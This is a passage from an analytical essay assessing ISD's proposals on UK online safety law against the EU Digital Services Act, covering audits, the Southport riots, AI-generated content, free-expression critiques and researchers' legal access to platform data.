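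ISD's comparison with Europe also overstates the DSA's crisis protocols, which are voluntary. A separate power lets the Commission require very large platforms to act once it has formally recognised a crisis.

### Does the Act lack audits?

ISD told the committee that independent audits like those under the DSA "are not envisaged" in the British Act. That is true of yearly audits, but section 104 lets Ofcom commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert, when it needs help to assess a possible breach or the risk of one. Ofcom appoints or approves the expert, and the company pays. Ofcom can also audit a company directly.

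The British expert is probably more independent than an auditor under the DSA, whom the company chooses and pays. But Ofcom must first decide that a particular company needs examining, whereas the DSA's audits are automatic. ISD's case for routine audits comes from experience. In its reply to Ofcom, it said that voluntary bodies such as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism produced marginal improvements slowly, while companies chose their own measures of success. A regulator that depends on those measures may not know which companies to send an expert to. ISD's demand is therefore still persuasive as a call for regular audits, although Britain does have some outside scrutiny, contrary to what ISD's evidence implied.

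### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport. False claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread within hours, and riots followed in several towns.

By 3 pm the next day, over 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned a false name for the attacker more than 30,000 times, according to ISD. One post with the name, by a paid "blue-tick" account called Europe Invasion, had 1.4 million views by 31 July. X showed the name in its "What's happening" panel and still suggested it in searches for "Southport" almost nine hours after police had said it was false. When analysts tried the same search on TikTok in December, the first suggestion was "southport cover up".

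ISD also examined 45,000 messages posted in 55 British far-right Telegram channels in the ten days after the attack. Anti-migrant hate rose by 246% and anti-Muslim hate by 276%. On X, use of anti-Muslim slurs more than doubled, to over 40,000 posts.

These figures are good evidence of how much people posted about the rumour and how visible it was. The search suggestions are especially useful evidence because the platforms generated them, so users' choices can't fully explain them. But the count of mentions includes people who were correcting the name, and people who viewed a post did not necessarily believe it. The figures also don't separate the effect of the rumour from the effects of the murders, or of the riots once they had begun. ISD did not compare places where people saw the rumour with similar places where they didn't, or trace what rioters had read.

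ISD also reports that far-right posting on Telegram as a whole rose by 327%. If that figure refers to the same channels and baseline as the figure for hateful messages, the channels became much busier, but the share of messages that were hateful fell slightly.

The evidence on Telegram supports ISD's demand on small, risky services better than its demands on recommender systems. ISD considers the platform's role in organising protests "outsized", but acknowledges that recommender systems matter less there. Better ranking on X might have kept some people from seeing the false name, but it would have done little about the plans people were making in Telegram channels.

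### What the test accounts show

Most of ISD's evidence on recommender systems comes from accounts that its analysts set up. In the YouTube study it cites, researchers created ten blank accounts for young men in Australia, used some of them to engage with right-wing content, and clicked through the recommended short videos. All ten accounts eventually received misogynist content. TikTok soon showed more Nazi videos to a dummy account that had engaged with ten of them. On X, 10 of the first 19 posts in one account's feed featured Hitler, praised Nazis or were clearly antisemitic.

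Tests like these show that a path to such content exists and how short it can be. They can't measure how many real users follow it, because the researchers decided what to click, and ten accounts are too few for a reliable average. The X result comes from one feed on one occasion. ISD says that researchers have been unable to gather large-scale evidence because they lack data, and it uses these studies to argue for more access.

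Analysts posing as a child searched TikTok for named figures in Islamic State. TikTok blocked some of the searches, but then suggested misspelled names that led to the same material. This test did not need a large sample, because a company can fix such a fault without knowing how many children have encountered it, and testing before release should catch it.

### The committee's report and AI chatbots

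In July 2025 the committee reported that the Act, even if fully in force, would have made little difference to the misleading posts, many of them legal, that preceded the riots. Among other things, it asked the government to make platforms demote misinformation that fact-checkers had identified, to legislate on generative AI and to require visible labels on AI-generated content. In October 2025 the government replied that it did not need a new law on generative AI, because the Act already covered AI-generated content.

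The committee and ISD agreed on labels, but ISD warned that calling genuine footage artificial would also mislead people and could make propagandists look more capable than they are. ISD had found 154 AI-generated or otherwise manipulated items about the 2024 US election that five large platforms had neither labelled nor removed. Together, the items had over 51 million impressions. After Iran launched drones at Israel in April 2024, ISD found 34 false or misleading images and videos on X, which drew 37 million views. Some of them were real footage from earlier wars, which AI labels would not catch.

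The government's answer on generative AI soon proved inadequate. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service or if it searches several websites, and separate rules apply to pornography. A chatbot that only interacts with one user at a time can fall outside the Act. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images in the standalone Grok service.

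Ministers then proposed a power to amend the Act by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an official watchdog, saw why this was tempting when technology moves so fast, but noted in *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026) that Parliament would get a single vote in each House, with no chance to amend the text. ISD had made a related point in 2019, insisting that Parliament should scrutinise every code.

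ISD does not ask for the Act to cover chatbots as such in any of its three submissions. It comes closest in its reply to Ofcom, which mentions tools that generate sexual deepfakes as services that may pose only one kind of risk, but an exceptionally severe one. ISD wants the duties of these services to depend on a full risk assessment.

### The free-expression case

British digital-rights groups think the Act's mechanism encourages companies to delete lawful speech. Global Partners Digital (2021) argued that the draft bill handed decisions about criminal law to companies. Many speech offences are so broad that prosecutors rely on guidance to decide which cases not to pursue, and the bill gave moderators no such guidance. Platforms would therefore remove posts that nobody would have prosecuted. The organisation wanted platforms to have a duty to remove a post only after a court had ruled it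 illegal. That would protect speech well, but given the delays Justitia found in European courts, most illegal posts would stay up for as long as they mattered.

Big Brother Watch (2021) objected that the draft bill required companies to "minimise" illegal content but only to "have regard to" free expression, so a cautious company would prioritise the first duty. It also feared that companies would remove distressing material of public importance, such as the video of George Floyd's murder. After the bill became law, its *Five things you need to know about the Online Safety Act* welcomed the removal of the "legal but harmful" provisions but maintained its other objections.

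More recent complaints concern how the law works in practice. More than 550,000 people signed a petition for repeal, which Parliament was due to debate in December 2025. *Petition Debate Online Safety Act* (Baker and Killock, 2025), the Open Rights Group's briefing for that debate, objects that a company may remove a post once it has reasonable grounds to infer that the post is illegal, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. It says companies also put age checks in front of material that is safe for teenagers, including forums where young people look for advice, because that is the easiest way to avoid liability. The checks also put personal data at risk, and a breach at Discord may have exposed the identity photographs of 70,000 users.

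ISD shares some of the concern about over-removal. It warned Ofcom that draft guidance on encouraging terrorism was loose enough to cover praise for the suffragettes or Malcolm X. It asked that companies give reasons for their moderation decisions and suggested a fast appeal for people whose posts were wrongly removed as terrorist content. Havlicek (2023) added in *Why the Online Safety Bill must include provisions for data access* that outside researchers could help protect free expression by checking how Ofcom applied the law. But ISD also expected many companies to find the guidance too complicated and to write terms of service broad enough to cover every offence in it. It mentioned this without objecting, although this is the outcome critics fear.

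Demos accepted that more content would probably be removed, and thought this justified where the risk of harm was significant and the rules were clear and consistent. ISD has not said this, and in its three submissions it also takes no position on age checks or on Ofcom's power to require scanning of encrypted messages, a power the Open Rights Group wants Parliament to abolish.

Baker and Killock of the Open Rights Group say that hobby forums, charities and community sites have closed or blocked British users because they could not manage the paperwork. They propose to exempt very small non-profit services that any reasonable person would consider low-risk, while letting Ofcom bring a dangerous one back under the rules. ISD partly agrees. It also wants risk to count for more than size, and in 2019 it warned against duties that small companies could not meet, but it differs over who has to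 act first. When Ofcom asked whether to exempt any services from keeping records of their risk assessments, ISD said no, at least until those services could "consistently demonstrate low levels of risk". A volunteer who runs a cycling forum would therefore have to do the paperwork to prove that the forum is harmless, whereas the Open Rights Group's proposal would require Ofcom to find a dangerous small site, such as a new 8chan, before the duties applied to it.

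## Access to platform data for independent researchers

Most of what ISD wants from platform law depends on researcher data access, a right or arrangement that lets people outside a company obtain its data for public-interest study. Without it, outsiders cannot judge the size of a harm, or whether a remedy works and is proportionate. For example, Colliver and colleagues point out that outsiders had almost no way to check YouTube's announcement that it had halved its recommendations of "borderline" videos and harmful misinformation.

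Companies sometimes have figures that researchers lack. An internal Facebook report from 2016 found that 64% of people who joined an extremist group on the site did so because Facebook's algorithm had recommended it, according to the Wall Street Journal. The public learned of this only through a leak four years later, and outsiders still can't examine how Facebook calculated the figure.

### The 2019 framework

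In its White Paper response, ISD (2019) also set out what companies should disclose. It divided transparency into four areas, with different audiences:

| Area | What ISD wanted disclosed | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Content and moderation | All posts in public spaces, with public account details and times | Anyone, subject to privacy limits |
| Advertising | Political adverts, their cost, targeting and actual audience, going back ten years | Anyone |
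| Complaints | An anonymised record of complaints, the decisions on them and the time taken | Institutions approved by the regulator |
| Algorithms | Purpose, training data and source code | The regulator's inspectors and any experts it brings in |

For public posts, the main tool would be an API, an interface that lets computer programs query a platform and collect data in bulk. ISD argued that without an API, a large platform's posts are not public in practice, because no one can read millions of them. The API would supply live and historical posts and let users search by keyword, link, account or date. It should be fast enough to download a day's data in under an hour, a week's in under six hours and the whole archive within a week. ISD took much of this specification from the Mozilla Foundation's recommendations for advertising archives.

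A public register would list everyone who collected data, along with details of their searches. Access to more sensitive data would be tiered, with the regulator and accredited institutions able to see more than the general public. ISD also suggested that an independent "data trust" could decide who gets access.

Twitter was ISD's model for data access. In 2019 its API gave researchers free access to public posts with generous limits, although free searches went back only seven days and ISD wanted thirty.

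### Which spaces are public

The framework requires someone to decide which online spaces are public. ISD proposed four criteria: the space's size, its purpose, its barriers to entry and the relationships between the people in it. The table applies them to three invented cases.

| Test | Open channel with 40,000 followers | Closed group with 8,000 members | One-to-one chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large | Large | Two people |
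| Purpose | Comment on national news | Could be public debate or mutual support | Personal conversation |
| Barriers to entry | None, and search engines index it | An administrator approves each member | Nobody else can join |
| Relationships | Mostly strangers | Mostly strangers | Usually people who know each other |
| Result | Public, so researchers should have access | Unclear, so private until somebody proves otherwise | Private, so outside the scope of research |

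Closed groups are hard to classify. If a group shares political news and its administrator admits everyone who asks, there is a good argument for treating it as public. If its members are survivors of domestic abuse, they can reasonably expect privacy, however large the group is. ISD does not say how to weigh the tests, set a size limit or say who would have to prove that a group is public. It called its list of tests incomplete and asked the government to consult further.

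ISD's presumption of privacy in doubtful cases protects ordinary users, but also people planning violence, who need only add an approval step to their group to benefit from it. By 2024 ISD was worried about this loophole, as its reply to Ofcom shows.

### How companies closed access

Facebook cut outsiders' access to its API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. The political consultancy had obtained data on up to 87 million users, which an academic's app had harvested. Colliver and colleagues accept that the cuts were meant to prevent abuse, but say the cuts also made it harder for researchers to expose deceptive political networks. The House of Commons obtained documents showing that Facebook had made special agreements giving some private companies wider access.

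In 2019 ISD held up Twitter, now X, as the standard for researcher access. By 2023 it had ended free access to its API and become one of the hardest platforms to study. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok offers a research API, but Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, call it "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever their owners or policies change, which is the main reason to require access by law.

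### Three legal answers

Germany acted first, with 2021 amendments to NetzDG that let researchers ask large social networks how they automatically detected illegal content. Researchers could also ask about the spread of posts that users had reported or the company had removed. They had to explain how they would protect the data. The clause did little to help researchers study lawful, unreported posts, which make up most of what ISD finds on far-right channels. Germany repealed the clause along with most of NetzDG in 2024.

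Article 40 of the DSA is much broader. It offers two routes to the data of very large platforms, both for research on the systemic risks that these companies must assess.

- **Public data, Article 40(12).** Researchers apply to the company. They need not belong to an institution, but must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The company must give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible.
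- **Non-public data, Article 40(4).** Researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply through a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, makes the decision. If it approves the project, it orders the company to provide the data.

The second route needed a delegated act with detailed rules, which the Commission adopted on 2 July 2025, as Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) report in *Time To Deliver*. The draft covered an application portal, data formats and mediation, but not access to public data under Article 40(12), according to DSA Observatory's *Researcher access to platform data*. The rules for public data therefore still depend on the wording of the DSA and how regulators and courts interpret it.

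ISD (2023) sent the Commission its views on the delegated act during a consultation in April and May 2023, and helped write a joint statement with Mozilla and others. In its press release, ISD says that access should overcome an "information asymmetry" between companies and everyone else, but does not list its recommendations. It adds that discussions with governments and regulators in the Digital Policy Lab shaped the submission. Some of what ISD tells regulators may therefore have come from regulators themselves.

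Britain has moved more slowly. In July 2023 peers from several parties tried to amend the Online Safety Bill so that ministers and Ofcom could force companies to open their data to researchers. Havlicek supported the amendments, arguing that British users would otherwise be less safe than Europeans. They failed, and the government conceded only that Ofcom would have 18 months to report on researchers' access. Ofcom could then recommend more access but not require it.

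ISD continued to ask for access in its 2024 reply to Ofcom and in its evidence to MPs, published in January 2025. In June 2025, the Data (Use and Access) Act gave ministers the power to make regulations requiring online services to supply information to independent researchers. It achieves some of what the peers wanted, but it does not oblige ministers to use the power, and researchers gain no right to data until they do. Ofcom's report in July set out three options: clearer guidance on existing law, new duties enforced by a regulator, or an independent intermediary to manage access. The third is close to the data trust that ISD suggested in 2019.

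### Applying for non-public data

Goanta and Iamnitchi were among the first to try Article 40(4). With a colleague, they wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's API, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

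The application failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the regulator found that the team had not justified the data and time periods it wanted, or shown that it could keep the data secure. The team members worked full time at universities, but the regulator did not accept that they had proved their status as researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for treating the application like a research grant bid, when it is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

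We can't tell from one refusal how often applications fail, and this one came before much of the official guidance. But two of the applicants had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on Article 40, so they knew more about it than most. In March 2026 they were still wondering whether anyone's application had succeeded.

### X and the Berlin court

The dispute over public data has been mostly about X. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe the Commission's reasons in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For the first five months that X was required to give researchers access, it had no process for assessing applications, and later it had three employees working on them part time. It rejected applicants for living outside the EU or because their research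 was not exclusively about EU risks. It also steered rejected applicants towards its paid API, where access equivalent to what it offered researchers cost at least $5,000 a month.

In May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of researchers' applications for data access. Some applicants may not have qualified, but the Commission's account of how X handled applications makes it hard to believe that most refusals were justified. The Commission also decided that X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping, or collecting public posts with a program that reads the site directly. Scraping lets researchers check whether an official API leaves anything out.

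In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping. A month earlier, the European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because the proposed audit was weak. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. X is also trying to overturn the fine in court, and the US government has said it will join the case on X's side, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

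Some researchers have gone to court rather than wait for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group in Berlin, wanted X's public data to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference around Hungary's election in April 2026. It had lost an earlier case about a German election because it took too long to sue. This time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A lower court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, but on 17 February 2026 Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to give the group access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June.

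The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce where they are based, without the high cost of suing in Ireland. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, believe it is the first such right any court has recognised. They work for the two organisations that brought the case, but they also note that other German courts are free to disagree. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a summary updated in October, notes that case law at EU level has not settled whether individuals can enforce the Act themselves.

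### What the official tools leave out

Researchers may not get useful data even after their applications are approved. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denies any breach. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding promises from Meta about how users report illegal content and appeal against decisions. The notice, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers, so the part of the case about data access appears to be unresolved.

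Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, measured how many posts were missing from Instagram's and TikTok's research tools. They ran test accounts on both platforms during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post in their recommendation feeds, and then looked for those posts in the tools. On Instagram, 49% of the posts were unavailable because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some of the lost posts had already been viewed millions of times.

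The exact percentages depend on what these accounts were shown, but the pattern is a serious problem for research on harm. The posts most likely to be missing are those a company has removed, which are often the ones researchers most need to see. Meta's tool also allows only 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

ISD's specification would have prevented some of this. An API that supplied all public posts in real time would have let researchers save them before they disappeared, and the download speeds ISD specifies are incompatible with Meta's quota. But for posts, the specification covers only the content, public account details and times. It omits the labels that show whether a platform has demoted a post or marked it as AI-generated, and Bekavac and Palmieri found that the research tools mostly remove these. Without them, researchers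 can study what users post but learn much less about how the platform treats those posts, which is the focus of systems regulation.

The follower threshold also shows why it still matters what counts as public. Article 40(12) covers data that is "publicly accessible" in a platform's interface, but the DSA does not define the phrase, and Meta has changed its own definition three times. Bekavac and Palmieri want the definition to include anything that a platform recommends to users. ISD's test supports this approach because it considers a post's potential reach, and a recommender system can give a small account a large audience.

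### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Havlicek compares platform research with environmental science. Scientists can test the water near an oil installation without the company's permission, and Havlicek thinks researchers should be able to study social media without the platforms' permission. The comparison is a good answer to companies that want to choose who studies them, but it does not address privacy. Unlike water samples, social media data can reveal people's religion or political opinions.

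ISD's safeguards protect closed groups and complaints better than public posts. Its presumption of privacy keeps researchers out of most closed groups, and complaints would be anonymous. But under the 2019 specification, any member of the public could search the API by account name and compile a file of everything a particular person had posted publicly. ISD foresaw that some data might need restrictions, but wanted public access to be the default.

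The DSA is more cautious. It gives access only to researchers, who must show that they can protect the data and that they need it. A Verfassungsblog article (2025) argues that this requirement already protects competing interests, so "publicly accessible" need not be read narrowly as well. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, by Slaughter and May, reports that TikTok sees a conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and has asked regulators to explain how companies can obey both. TikTok's request is fair, but X's objection is weaker because, as Bekavac and Palmieri point out, X was selling equivalent data to anyone who could pay. Those sales don't prove that sharing the data is harmless, but they make it hard for X to argue that researchers in particular are the danger.

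ISD responds convincingly to concerns about trade secrets. It asked for researchers to see posts and adverts, and left source code to a regulator's inspectors, who would normally work on the company's own systems. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act goes further by opening non-public data to researchers, but a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security if it suggests another way to supply the data. Another concern is that people who learn how a platform detects abuse will evade detection. Colliver and colleagues call such concerns valid but do not think they rule out outside scrutiny. The concerns are a reason to put details of detection in a restricted tier of access.

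Misuse is harder to prevent. An API open to everyone would also serve political consultants and hostile governments. ISD's public register might deter some of them, but others could register through a front organisation and have the data before anyone noticed. Vetting has gaps too. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* suggests that a government could pressure a university into handing over data, and questions whether regulators have adequate means to reject such an application.

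The register could also endanger honest researchers. The House Judiciary Committee has published the names of European disinformation researchers, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, and the US has imposed sanctions on some people involved in enforcing the DSA. A public list of who searched for what would make researchers easier for officials or the extremists they study to target. ISD proposed the register in 2019, before any of this happened. A register that only the regulator could read would keep much of the deterrent effect and put researchers at less risk.

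Stricter vetting reduces these dangers but excludes more researchers. If experienced academics at two universities could not satisfy the Irish regulator, a small charity without its own lawyers has little chance of obtaining non-public data. The lighter checks for public data are therefore especially important to groups like ISD.

X has also disputed who counts as a researcher. It told the Berlin court that only individuals could qualify, and that Democracy Reporting International was "an activist organization with political objectives". The court rejected both arguments. The DSA requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests but doesn't require them to be politically neutral. Critics could also call ISD activist, since it campaigns for platform laws and monitors companies for the Commission. A campaigning group may choose its questions and examples to suit its case. Other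 researchers can correct for that if they have access to the same posts, but a company can't correct it by refusing the group data. ISD's original proposal for a public API would have given its opponents that access without anyone having to decide whether they were researchers.
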